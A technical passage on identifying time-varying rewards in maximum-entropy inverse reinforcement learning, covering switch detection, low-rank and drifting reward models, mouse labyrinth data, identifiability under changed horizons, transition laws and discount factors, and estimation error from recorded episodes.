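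The proof of the lemma has a gap. Suppose a constant reward r fits a stretch with end values w, and we need a constant reward that fits with end values V. The paper's proof adds γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [w(s′) − V(s′)] to the reward at the last decision of the stretch and leaves the reward at the other steps unchanged. The policy stays the same, but the lemma requires a constant reward, and the new reward is no longer constant. The August 2025 preprint and the final conference text have the same proof.

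One potential applied at every step closes the gap. Let ψ = V − w and define

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + ψ(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) ψ(s′)

throughout the stretch. The soft values rise by ψ at every step, including the end, where w + ψ = V. This is stationary shaping, so r′ is constant and the policy is unchanged. The lemma is therefore true, and so is the theorem that the search finds the fewest switches.

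The paper's construction and the potential ψ give different rewards for the earlier recording of nine of the ten two-room decisions if we replace its end values with zero. The paper's construction keeps the true reward for the first eight decisions and adds 1 for going to R at the ninth, which creates a switch. The potential ψ gives the constant reward found earlier, 1 for each arrival in R.

The repaired lemma also covers the final stretch, so the greedy switch times don't depend on g. Wrongly setting g = 0 distorts the recovered rewards but doesn't change the switch times.

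### What a minimal number of switches leaves open

Several rewards may share the smallest number of switches, and the greedy search returns the one whose switches come earliest. Suppose the two-room agent has ten decisions and earns 1 for each step it begins in R up to t = 4 or in L from t = 5. It goes to R with probability 0.731 at the first four decisions, 0.269 at the next five and 0.5 at the last. A constant reward that favours L is consistent with every decision from t = 4 onwards, because the reward at t = 4 does not affect the choice at t = 4. The search therefore puts the switch at t = 4 instead of t = 5.

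The misplaced switch also distorts the earlier reward. For t = 0 to 3, the search must now find a reward that doesn't change over time, given that L is worth 1 more than R afterwards. The only candidate, up to a constant, gives 2 for each arrival in R and −1 for each step begun there. The result fits perfectly and has one switch, like the true reward, but it describes a different agent. Whenever the true reward depends only on the state, the search puts the last switch at least one step too early.

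Shehab, Tercan and Ozay remark that if the features are known, the problem simplifies to a search over their weights. The greedy search then loses its guarantee, because the potential ψ may turn a weighted sum of the features into a reward that is no longer one. In the example, let the features be "begun in L" and "begun in R". The search again assigns decisions 4 to 9 to one stretch, and the resulting soft values make L worth 1 more than R at t = 4. No state-only reward is then consistent with the agent's preference for R at t = 3, so the search cannot continue, although the true reward satisfies every constraint with a single switch.

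Some switches can't be detected from the policy, such as the one in the two-room reward that favours L at the last decision, and the search misses them. The true reward is always one of the candidates, so with an exact policy the search may report too few switches but never too many.

The method may also fail to determine the reward within each stretch. If the final stretch is too short or lacks the necessary variety of paths, some potential ψ remains free. This potential changes the soft values at the start of the stretch, and so adds stationary shaping to the reward of the preceding stretch. If the switch times are known and every stretch passes the rank test for a constant reward, the policy determines each reward up to its own constant.

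### How much data the switches need

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay tested the search on a 5-by-5 grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay, with 50 decisions per episode. They drew five switch times at random. The first reward had a random value between 0 and 1 for each state and action. At each switch they added random amounts between 0 and β, with β rising from 0.1 to 0.4 over the episode. They repeated this for ten reward functions.

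They scored the recovered stretches against the true ones using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 on average for random groupings.

| Episodes observed | Agreement with the true stretches | Switches found (true number 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.968 | 4.8 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.881 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.726 | 3.5 |
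| 800,000 | 0.674 | 3.0 |
| 400,000 | 0.566 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 0.393 | 1.1 |

The exact policy gave a perfect score in this experiment because the random rewards differ between actions, so each switch affects the choice at the step where it happens. With state-only rewards, the last switch would have shifted, as in the two rooms.

The method needs millions of episodes partly because of how it handles sampling error. With estimated probabilities, no constant reward would fit any long stretch exactly, so the search accepts a reward if it matches every log-probability within a tolerance. The tolerance is ε/(π̂ − ε), where π̂ is the estimated probability and ε = √(log(2/(1−δ))/(2N)) for N visits to that state at that time. The experiment set the confidence level δ to 0.9999. If visits were spread evenly over the 25 cells, the tolerance for an action with probability 0.2 would be about 0.02 with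 8 million episodes, 0.06 with 1 million and 0.14 with 200,000. The smallest changes in the experiment add at most 0.1 to any reward, so the search can miss them when the tolerance is 0.14.

A low count from a modest sample is weak evidence that the agent's goals were stable, because the method is designed to return the simplest reward consistent with the data, and a smaller sample rules out fewer rewards.

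### A few features that nobody has specified

The observer may believe that a few unknown features determine the reward. Then r_t = Uα_t, where the columns of U are the features and α_t holds their weights at time t. The rewards form a matrix with one column per time step and one row per state–action pair. If K features suffice, this matrix has rank at most K, so Shehab, Tercan and Ozay look for the lowest-rank matrix whose rewards fit the policy.

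Minimising the rank of the matrix is hard, so one can instead minimise its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. This makes the problem convex, so a solver can find a global minimum. But the nuclear norm also penalises large rewards, and minimising it doesn't always give the lowest rank.

The two rooms, with g = 0, show both effects. For any x from 0 to 1, suppose the agent earns (1−x)/2 for going to R at t = 0 and −(1−x)/2 for going to L, then x/2 for starting t = 1 in R and −x/2 for starting it in L. Each of these rewards reproduces the policy, since the log-odds of going to R at t = 0 are (1−x) + x = 1. Each also has a nuclear norm of 1, the smallest possible, but the reward matrix has rank 1 if x is 0 or 1 and rank 2 otherwise. The original reward, 1 for each step begun in R, has rank 1 but a nuclear norm of 2, so the method would never return it. Minimizing the norm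 also doesn't determine how much the agent values R at the last decision, since x can be anything from 0 to 1.

Even if the rank is right, the features are not unique. Replacing U by UB and α_t by B⁻¹α_t, for any invertible matrix B, gives the same rewards. For example, any reward that combines the features "home" and "water" can also be written using "home plus water" and "home minus water". At best, the method recovers the set of all weighted sums of the features.

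Shehab, Tercan and Ozay ran their test on a grid with a home cell in the top left corner and a water cell at the bottom. The weights of the two features followed a random walk over 50 steps. After recovering a reward, they projected the features onto the true ones and standardised the weights, and the results then closely matched the truth. Someone studying a real animal would not know the true features, so they would have to interpret the recovered ones directly.

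They also compared the method with the one Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) presented in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, which produced similar but noisier features. They ran it on far fewer episodes because it didn't scale to the larger samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the assumptions.

The transfer test measured how well the recovered rewards predict behaviour in new environments. Each method learned a reward from the exact policy on the open grid, and that reward was then used to compute a soft-optimal policy for each of two altered grids. One had walls, and the other had sticky cells, where the agent stays put with probability 0.8 whatever action it takes. The table shows the log-likelihood of behaviour generated by the true reward. Values closer to zero are better.

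| Policy used for the prediction | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal for the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| From the low-rank reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| From the reward of Ashwood and colleagues' method | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| From a time-constant reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |
| Open-grid policy, reused unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |

The last row, reusing the old policy, is a useful baseline because it requires no reward. The low-rank reward closed 94% of the gap between this baseline and the true reward on the grid with walls, and 73% on the sticky grid. The time-constant reward did worse than the baseline on both grids, even though the researchers had given it the true features. The method of Ashwood and colleagues did worse than the baseline on one grid and better on the other. The true weights followed the random walk that this method assumes,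 which should have helped it.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one small grid, and the paper doesn't report their spread. They also depend on the low-rank assumption, which holds here because the researchers built the reward from two features. Every reward in the equivalence class would have fitted equally well on the original grid, so the fit there could not have shown which one would transfer.

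### Weights that drift slowly

Ashwood and colleagues wanted to infer what mice value as they explore a maze, and how this changes over time. They model the reward as r_t(s) = Σ_k α_{k,t} u_k(s), where each u_k is a "goal map" that assigns a value to every place, and α_{k,t} is the weight of that map at time t. Each weight follows a random walk with small Gaussian steps. The method alternates between updating the maps and the weights until the model fits the recorded choices as well as it can, subject to a penalty for large map values and abrupt changes in weight.

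With 127 places and T time steps, K maps need (127 + T)K parameters instead of 127T. The random walk reduces the effective number further.

They first simulated 200 episodes of 50 steps on a 5-by-5 grid, with one map for home and one for water, and recovered both maps and their weights after correcting for shifts and rescaling. Two and three maps predicted held-out episodes equally well, so the data alone did not determine the number of maps. They chose two to compare the result with the true maps and weights.

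The real data came from an earlier experiment in which mice moved freely through a dark labyrinth for seven hours. At each of the 127 junctions and end points, a mouse could stay, turn left, turn right or reverse. Ten of the mice were short of water and could find it at one end point. The other ten were not, and their maze had no water port. Each mouse made over a hundred trips from its home port.

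The trips varied a lot, so Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to pick out similar ones. This also removed roughly the first 25 trips of each animal, leaving 200 trips for the thirsty mice and 207 for the others. The researchers fitted the model to about 80% of each set and tested it on the rest.

For the thirsty mice, the model recovered a water map and a home map. The water port had the highest reward at the start of a trip, and home overtook it after about six seconds. For the other mice, the model recovered a home map and an "explore" map, which had a low value at home, a very high value at a nearby junction and moderate values at many places in the maze. The weight of the explore map was positive at the start of a trip, and the reward for home rose towards the end. For them, the location of the thirsty mice's water port was worth no more than the average place. In both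 groups, the model predicted held-out trips much better than two methods that assume a constant reward.

The method found no water preference in the second group, which is a good sign because nothing prevented it from inferring a false one. The better predictions are also solid evidence that the mice behaved differently at different points in a trip, but they don't show that the animals' rewards changed, since other models can also produce such behaviour.

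Memory could also explain the water's declining weight. The weights depend only on time, so a mouse that reached the water after four seconds and one that hadn't yet found it have the same reward at the fifth second. If each mouse valued water until it drank and home afterwards, the average attraction to water would decline similarly, but the reward would be constant if the state included whether the mouse had drunk. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the reward switch between modes and depend on the animal's history, and reports that this outperformed models without history on animal data.

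Planning could also produce an apparent change in reward. In the paper's formula for Q at time t, the future value also has the index t, whereas the soft Bellman recursion would use t+1. Read literally, the formula describes a mouse that plans at every moment as if its current reward would last forever. A mouse that foresees wanting to be home in five seconds would set off earlier, and fitting this model would attribute the early departure to an early change in reward. The index may be a typo, but it affects what the data can determine. Under the literal reading, the policy at the first step depends on the reward at that step, whereas under the recursion it does not.

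The estimate itself also depends heavily on the assumptions. Ashwood and colleagues fitted the labyrinth model to about 4,000 decisions from 200 trips, or around 20 per trip. That is an average of fewer than two decisions for each combination of place and time, whereas the 200,000 episodes in the switching experiment gave an average of 8,000 visits to each combination. The mouse study could work with so little data because the random-walk assumption determines whatever the choices don't, including the level of the reward at each step.

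The smooth curves in the results are therefore partly a product of the prior. If a mouse switched goals abruptly but at a different moment on each trip, averaging over trips would also produce a gradual curve. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* (2023) models an animal as switching between a small number of goals. On several animal datasets it predicted behaviour better than the methods it was compared with, and its results suggest that a step function describes the changes of goal better than a smooth curve.

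## Choosing further observations that narrow the set of rewards

Sparse switches, shared features and smooth weights are all assumptions used to select a reward. Observing the agent again under other conditions can replace some of them with evidence. If g is known and the policy is known in every state at every time, a reward that may vary over time still has Tn free parameters. Some experiments greatly reduce that number, while others leave it unchanged.

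### Why a known bonus doesn't help

Adding a known bonus b_t(s, a) to the agent's own reward, or a known bonus h(s) in the final state, and observing how the agent reacts does not narrow the set of rewards. Two rewards that share a policy differ by a potential term. Adding the same bonus to both leaves that difference unchanged, so they also share a policy after the bonus.

The observer can even compute the reaction in advance. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove for infinite horizons that the new policy depends only on the old policy and the change in reward. Over a finite horizon, start from W_T = h and work backwards:

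K_t(s, a) = b_t(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) W_{t+1}(s′),

W_t(s) = λ log Σ_a π_t(a | s) exp(K_t(s, a)/λ).

The new policy is π_t(a | s) exp((K_t(s, a) − W_t(s))/λ), and the original reward does not appear in this formula. In the two-room example with two decisions, adding a reward of 1 for ending in R raises the probability of going to R at t = 1 from 0.5 to 0.731 and leaves it at 0.731 at t = 0, whichever reward in the class is the true one.

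The experiment is still useful for checking the model and measuring the temperature. If the agent goes to R at t = 1 with probability 0.622 instead of 0.731, the bonus has shifted the log-odds by 0.5, so λ is 2. Replacing an unknown terminal reward with a known one also changes the agent's last choice, and that change shows how much the agent valued the old final states, but the running reward still has Tn free numbers.

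*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with showing that more data under the same transition law and discount factor can't remove this freedom either.

### Shortening the episode

Suppose the observer also watches episodes that end at an earlier time T′, with the same rewards r_0, …, r_{T′−1} and a known terminal reward. A change in the reward now has to go unnoticed in both sets of episodes. Let φ be its potential in the long episodes and ψ its potential in the short ones, so that ψ_{T′} = 0. At the last decision of the short episodes, both must describe the same change:

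φ_{T′−1}(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) φ_{T′}(s′) = ψ_{T′−1}(s).

The sum is the only term that could depend on the action, so the expected value of φ_{T′} must be the same under every action. In many environments only constant functions have this property, as in the earlier analysis of state-only rewards. In those environments, one free number remains at time T′ instead of n.

Suppose the observer also sees episodes in the two rooms with a single decision and no terminal reward. With no later rewards to consider, the agent chooses by r_0 alone. Under the original reward it chooses evenly, so staying and moving earn the same at t = 0. The log-odds of 1 in favour of R in the two-decision episodes must then come entirely from V_1, so V_1(R) − V_1(L) = 1. Since the agent also chooses evenly at t = 1, both actions in state s earn V_1(s) − 0.693 at that time, and r_1 is 1 higher in R than in L. This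 recovers r_1 up to a constant without assuming that the reward is constant in time. The reward that favours L at the last decision fits the two-decision episodes exactly, but under it the agent would move from L with probability 0.881 in the one-decision episode, not 0.5.

This argument fails if the agent doesn't know that the episode is shorter. An observer who interrupts the agent without warning after one decision sees it move from L with probability 0.731, as before. If the observer assumes the agent knew the episode would end there, they would conclude that moving earns 1 more than staying at t = 0 and that the agent doesn't care which room it is in at t = 1. The observer also has to know the terminal reward at the new end, since an unknown one could explain any choice there.

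The rewards must also depend on the time elapsed. If they depend on the time left, the single decision earns r_1, and the experiment repeats the last decision of the longer episode. For the same reason, a shorter horizon adds nothing when the reward is constant in time and the observer knows the whole policy. If the observer sees only episodes, a shorter horizon can still reveal choices missing from the longer ones. In the three-state example, three-decision episodes from A begin with the one choice that never appears in the four-decision episodes, and observing that choice determines the reward up to a constant.

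### Changing the transition law

The best-known result concerns two agents who share a reward that is constant in time, in processes that never end, but who face different transition laws P and P̃ or different discount factors γ and γ̃. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_{s′} P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′), for every s and a,

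has no solution in which both w and w̃ vary with the state. If the condition holds, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, provided that some reward fits both. Each side of the equation is a change in reward that goes unnoticed in one environment, so a solution is a change that goes unnoticed in both. Adamczyk and colleagues reach the same condition from shaping: identification fails when one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the reward into the same altered reward. (Their printed equation interchanges s and s′, and the proof by Cao and colleagues drops a tilde from the second agent's value function.)

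*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a rank test for whether two environments are value-distinguishing. The test uses a matrix with one row per state–action pair and 2n columns, where n is the number of states. The first n columns hold I − γP and the last n hold I − γ̃P̃, where each row of I has a 1 in the column for the current state and 0 elsewhere. The environments are value-distinguishing exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. In all 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was 35, as required.

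For a fixed horizon and a reward that may vary over time, the condition takes a different form. Suppose a change in the reward goes unnoticed under both laws, with potentials φ_t and φ̃_t. Both potentials are zero at time T, so they are equal at T−1. One step earlier,

φ_{T−2}(s) − φ̃_{T−2}(s) = Σ_{s′} [γP(s′ | s, a) − γ̃P̃(s′ | s, a)] φ_{T−1}(s′).

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the right-hand side can't either. The time-indexed condition is therefore that only constant functions f make Σ_{s′} [γP(s′ | s, a) − γ̃P̃(s′ | s, a)] f(s′) the same for every action in each state. If it holds, φ_{T−1} is constant, so φ_{T−2} and φ̃_{T−2} differ by a constant. The same argument then applies to φ_{T−2} and so on back to φ_1, and the observer learns each of r_1, …, r_{T−1} up to its own constant. The condition is also necessary, because if some non-constant f makes the sum the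 same for every action in each state, adding f to r_1 and compensating in r_0 changes neither policy. Without the second law, the observer would need a series of experiments with every shorter horizon to learn as much.

If the door between the two rooms is locked under the second transition law, moving leaves the agent where it is. Both actions then lead to the same future, so any preference between them must come from the immediate reward. The agent chooses evenly under the original reward, but under the reward that favours L at the end, it would choose to move from L at t = 0 with probability 0.881.

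The calculation assumes that trying a locked door earns the same r_t(s, a) as walking through an open one. Suppose the agent instead earns 1 for arriving in R at t = 0, counting a stay there as an arrival, and nothing at t = 1. With the door open, it goes to R with probability 0.731 and then chooses each action with equal probability. With the door locked, its action doesn't affect where it ends up, so it always chooses each action with equal probability. The original reward would produce the same behavior, so the observer wrongly infers that the agent prefers R at t = 1. Checking the combined equations does not reveal the error. The one-decision episode avoids it, because the door still works and the agent moves from L with probability 0.731. An observer who suspects that the agent values outcomes more than actions should therefore change the horizon first.

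### Laws that are too similar

Observations can pass a rank test and still require many episodes to distinguish between rewards. If the door sticks 5% of the time instead of being locked, the time-indexed condition still holds, but the probability of trying to leave L at t = 0 is 0.721 under the original reward and 0.741 under the reward that favours L at the end. Telling these apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 5,500 episodes, compared with about a dozen for the locked door.

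*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a starker case with two states and a reward of 1 for being in one of them. Actions have no effect under the first transition law, and under the second, one action in one state shifts the probability of the next state by a small β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero, yet the reward with its sign reversed fits the first agent exactly and the second almost exactly. The paper proposes replacing the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which measure how far apart the two sets of undetectable changes lie.

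Errors in the estimated transition laws can also make a matrix that fails the rank test appear to pass. Rolland and colleagues prove that the true matrix passes if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each action's transition matrix and k is the number of actions.

### Changing the discount factor

If only the discount factor changes, the time-indexed condition reduces to the rank condition on P that applied to state-only rewards. Rolland and colleagues find the same requirement for infinite horizons. In the two-room example, halving the discount factor to γ̃ = 0.5 lowers the agent's log-odds of going to R at t = 0 from 1 to 0.5, so V_1(R) − V_1(L) = 1.

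Cao and colleagues tested this numerically with 10 states and 5 actions. Using one policy, with γ = 0.95, they found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were far from the true reward. After adding a second policy, with γ = 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors, from all six random starting points.

The observer has to know both discount factors. In the two rooms, if γ̃ is unknown, any advantage of at least 0.5 for R over L at t = 1 fits both agents. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors, and notes that not knowing these factors enlarges the set of possible rewards. Comparing agents with different discount factors suits software that someone can retrain with a chosen γ. People can't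 adjust their patience on request, so the observer would need two people who differ in patience and in nothing else that matters.

### What the agent cannot influence

Some ambiguity in the reward remains after any number of these experiments. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather, is unaffected by the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Adding a reward that depends only on the weather never changes the agent's choices, whatever the horizon, discount factor or transition law. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any number of experts, even if the weather evolves differently for each.

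One example is a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates regardless of its choices. The model has 400 states, so identifying the reward from two experts would require a matrix of rank 799, but the rank is 552. If the observer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they can recover all three weights exactly. On a windy grid, each new expert with a different wind distribution narrowed the set of possible rewards up to the fourth, and further experts did not narrow it.

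The level of r_0 in each state is also still undetermined, but an observer can learn about it by letting the agent choose its starting state. In the two-room example, V_0(R) − V_0(L) = 1, so the agent would choose to start in R with probability 0.731. If the agent can choose any state and the choice itself earns no reward, these choices determine V_0, and therefore φ_0, up to a constant.

### Other starting states and changing laws

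If the reward may vary over time, adding starting states only fills gaps in the observed policy. For the two-room agent that always started in L, adding episodes from R removes only one free number. Additional starting states may narrow the set of rewards much further if the reward is constant over time, as in the three-state example, where starting some episodes in B determined the reward.

Observing one expert in a changing environment can also replace observing several experts. Rolland and colleagues suggest this for an expert who adapts to the changes while its reward stays fixed. Suppose the agent that must move at every step on a chessboard grid has one move blocked at a single step, so that trying it leaves the agent where it is. If an odd number of decisions follows and γ = 1, trying the blocked move changes how many of those decisions the agent makes on dark squares, so if the agent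 knows about the block when it chooses, its choice at that step reveals whether dark squares earn more than light ones.

This works only because the reward is constant in time. If the reward can vary with time, the inversion formula still holds with P_t in place of P, and Tn numbers remain undetermined no matter how the transition law changes.

### Comparing the options

The table orders the options by how much freedom they leave in a time-varying reward with a known g, assuming that the rank conditions hold. The third column covers the two-room example with ten decisions, where the reward has 40 numbers.

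| Further observation | Numbers left free | Two rooms, ten decisions | What the observer must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bonus | Tn | 20 | Nothing more, but the reward stays as ambiguous as before |
| Every starting state | Tn | 20 (21 when starting only in L) | The reward doesn't depend on where the agent started |
| One shorter horizon | Tn − n + 1 | 19 | The agent knows the new horizon, and rewards depend on elapsed time |
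| Agent chooses its starting state | Tn − n + 1 | 19 | Choosing earns nothing in itself |
| Every shorter horizon | n + T − 1 | 11 | As for one shorter horizon |
| Second discount factor | n + T − 1 | 11 | The observer knows both factors, and the agents share a reward |
| Second transition law | n + T − 1 | 11 | The agent knows the new law, and rewards depend on the action, whatever its outcome |
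| Second transition law, and agent chooses its starting state | T | 10 | Both sets of assumptions |

The T constants in the last row disappear if the agent can end the episode early and earn a known amount afterwards, because exiting fixes the level of the potential.

Before running an experiment, the observer can compute which changes to r_t no data from it could reveal. To do this, the observer writes the inversion formula for each condition, with the same r_t but separate soft values, and sets the logarithms and terminal rewards to zero. The solutions for r_t are the undetectable changes.

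After the experiment, the surplus equations test whether the reward was the same in both conditions. In the example with two rooms and two decisions, observing the agent with the door open and with it locked gives 8 policy numbers. These determine only 5 numbers in the reward, so 3 equations remain as checks. One check is that the agent's action probabilities at t = 1 are the same whether the door is open or locked, since nothing follows that decision. If a check fails, either the reward differs between the conditions or the agent misunderstood one of them.

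### Picking the most informative law

When demonstrations are hard to collect, the order in which transition laws are tried matters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers a soft-optimal expert with a fixed horizon, a known temperature, and a reward that is constant in time and a weighted sum of known features. The method first cycles through the available environments, which differ in transition law and starting distribution. It then repeatedly picks the environment expected to give the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After this first phase, the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments.

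In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. This version also did better than the full method in the more varied tests, though the guarantee doesn't cover it. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert moved at random in these mazes, which showed that all the squares it could reach earned the same reward.

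Careful selection gave no advantage when all the environments gave the same information about the reward. When the environments differed by similar amounts, the method ended up choosing them about equally often. The method helped most when the differences were uneven. In those cases, it mostly chose a few broadly useful environments and the one least like the others.

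## Estimating the reward from recorded episodes

An observer who has only recordings must estimate the policy from how often the agent took each action. Turning those frequencies into a reward takes four steps:

1. For each time t and state s, count the episodes in which the agent was in s at time t, and how many times it then took each action a.
2. Divide the second count by the first to get the estimate π̂_t(a | s).
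3. Multiply the logarithm of the estimate by λ. With g = 0, this gives an estimate of the myopic reward.
4. Add v_t(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v_{t+1}(s′), using whichever soft values v_t the observer's assumptions select.

If the observer knows P and fixes v_t in advance, the error in r_t(s, a) is λ times the error in log π̂_t(a | s), and errors at other steps don't affect it. Errors from different steps combine when the observer uses the data to choose v_t, for instance by requiring the reward to be constant in time.

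Suppose we record 1,000 episodes of the two-room agent with two decisions, always starting in L, and the counts match the true probabilities. About 366 episodes go "move, stay" and about 134 go "stay, move". Each path includes one move from L, so if the reward doesn't change over time, the paths' total rewards differ only by the reward for staying in R minus the reward for staying in L. The log-ratio of the counts estimates this difference as 1.0, with a standard error of √(1/366 + 1/134) = 0.10. If the observer also assumes that the reward depends only on the room, the first choice is enough to estimate the same difference. About 731 episodes begin with a move and 269 with a stay, so the estimate is log(731/269) = 1.0, with a standard error of 0.07. Comparing the two paths would take about twice as many episodes to reach this accuracy.

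### Why one long recording is not enough

For a stationary policy, Cao and colleagues use a single long run to estimate the probability of an action in a given state as the fraction of visits to that state in which the agent took the action. The estimate converges if the agent can get from any state to any other, because every return to the state is another sample of the same choice.

With a fixed horizon, each time step occurs only once per episode. In the two rooms, 10,000 decisions by an agent with a stationary policy are enough to estimate one probability in each room. If the policy depends on time and the decisions come from 1,000 episodes of ten steps, there are 20 probabilities to estimate, one for each room at each step. Longer episodes don't help, since each added step brings new probabilities to estimate. Only the transition law can be estimated from all the steps together, provided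 that it doesn't change with time.

Pooling decisions made in the same room at different time steps can bias the reward estimate, and more data does not remove the bias. Suppose that the agent with two decisions is in L equally often at both steps. It moves with probability 0.731 at t = 0 and 0.5 at t = 1, so the pooled frequency is 0.616. The pooled log-odds are 0.47, while the true values are 1 at t = 0 and 0 at t = 1. An analyst who assumes a stationary policy, a discount factor near 1, and a reward that depends only on the room would estimate the reward for R at about half its true value.

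Pooled frequencies also depend on where the episodes start, although the agent's preferences do not. If every episode starts in L, the pooled log-odds of moving from L rise to 0.76. The agent is in R only at t = 1, so it appears indifferent there. No reward that depends only on the room can explain why an agent would want to reach R but be indifferent about staying.

Comparing the action frequencies in one state at different times is a direct check for the effect of the deadline. With 100 episodes from L, the agent is in L at t = 1 about 27 times, and the gap between 0.731 and 0.5 is only slightly more than two standard errors, so a small sample can easily hide the effect. With 1,000 episodes, the gap is nearly seven standard errors.

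### How rare actions affect the error

If the episodes visit a state n times at a given time step, the standard error of log π̂ is approximately √((1 − π)/(πn)). This is 1/√n for an action with probability 0.5 and almost ten times as large for one with probability 0.01. The largest errors in a table of recovered rewards therefore come from the rarest actions.

An action with probability 0.01 has a 37% chance of never being taken in 100 visits, and its estimated reward is then minus infinity. Analysts often avoid this by adding a small number to every count. With two actions, adding 0.5 makes the logarithm of the estimated probability −5.31 and adding 1 makes it −4.62, so the choice between them changes the estimated reward by 0.68 when λ = 1.

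*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* derives its tolerance for finding reward switches, given earlier, from a bound on this error. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least δ an observed frequency differs from the true probability by at most

ε = √(log(2/(1−δ)) / (2n)).

The slope of the logarithm is 1/π, so a gap of ε matters more when π is small. If the true probability is at least α, and ε < α, then with the same confidence

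|log π̂ − log π| ≤ ε/(α − ε).

For the two-room agent in L at t = 0, with δ = 0.95 and 1,000 visits, ε = √(3.689/2000) = 0.043. For staying, α = 0.269 and the bound is 0.043/(0.269 − 0.043) = 0.19. For moving, it is 0.043/(0.731 − 0.043) = 0.06. Because there are only two actions, the errors in the two frequencies are equal in size, so both bounds hold at the same time and the estimated log-odds are within 0.25 of the true value of 1. The table compares the bound with 1.96 standard errors. About 95% of estimates fall within that distance of the true value.

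| Probability of the action | Bound, 1,000 visits | 1.96 standard errors, 1,000 visits | Bound, 100,000 visits | 1.96 standard errors, 100,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731 | 0.062 | 0.038 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 0.269 | 0.190 | 0.102 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | none, since ε > α | 0.617 | 0.753 | 0.062 |

The bound is reasonable for common actions but very loose for rare ones. For an action with probability 0.01, the bound requires 2.2 million visits to guarantee an error below 0.1, whereas the standard error suggests about 38,000. This is because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the variance of a fair coin, and the count of a rare action varies much less.

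In practice α is unknown, so Shehab, Tercan and Ozay replace it with the estimate π̂. They justify this for large samples, but it is safe whenever π̂ > ε, because if π̂ is within ε of the true probability, both are at least π̂ − ε.

The confidence level applies to the probability of one action in one state at one time. The switching experiment had 50 × 25 × 5 = 6,250 such probabilities, each with δ = 0.9999. The allowed failure probabilities add up to 0.625, so the joint guarantee is weak even at that level, although actual failures are rarer because the inequality is loose.

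To see how the error affects the reward, the observer can use linear programming to find the largest and smallest values of any quantity of interest among the rewards that stay within these tolerances. For the 1,000 two-room episodes, with a constant reward and 95% tolerances, staying in R is worth between 0.44 and 1.56 more than staying in L. This interval is wider than the 0.80 to 1.20 given by the ordinary standard error because it allows every error to take its worst value at once.

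### Fitting the reward instead of the policy

Pooling data from different steps assumes that the steps share a policy. A sounder approach is to assume that they share a reward, or a few feature weights, and to fit those directly. There are two common ways to do this.

Maximum likelihood runs the soft Bellman recursion for a candidate reward, adds up the log-probabilities of the recorded actions, and adjusts the reward to maximise that sum. Min-max inverse reinforcement learning instead picks the reward r that minimises J*(r) minus the average total reward in the recordings, where J*(r) is the highest expected total of reward plus weighted entropy that the agent could achieve. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the minimum occurs where the soft-optimal policy produces the same average feature totals as the recordings, which is the matching condition that Ziebart and colleagues started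 from.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* connects the two methods through an identity that holds for every single episode:

J*(r) − Σ_t r_t(s_t, a_t) + luck = −λ Σ_t log π_t(a_t | s_t).

The luck term sums, over the starting state and every later transition, the soft value of the state that occurred minus the soft value expected before it was drawn. It averages zero over the population of episodes, so with unlimited data the min-max loss is λ times the likelihood loss and both methods choose the same rewards. They also agree in a finite sample if the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, because the luck term is then zero.

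Maximum likelihood and the min-max fit can disagree when transitions are random. Suppose an agent starts in L with two decisions to make and earns θ for a step begun in R. The door from L to R opens only half the time, so the agent tries it with probability e^{θ/2}/(1 + e^{θ/2}), which is 0.622 for θ = 1. Suppose that in 100 episodes the agent tries the door 62 times and gets through 37 times, when 31 would be expected. Maximum likelihood uses only the choices and estimates θ = 2 log(62/38) = 0.98. The min-max fit selects the θ for which the agent would reach R in 37% of episodes. This requires trying the door with probability 0.74, so the estimate is θ = 2.09. The min-max estimate is too high because the door happened to open more often than expected.

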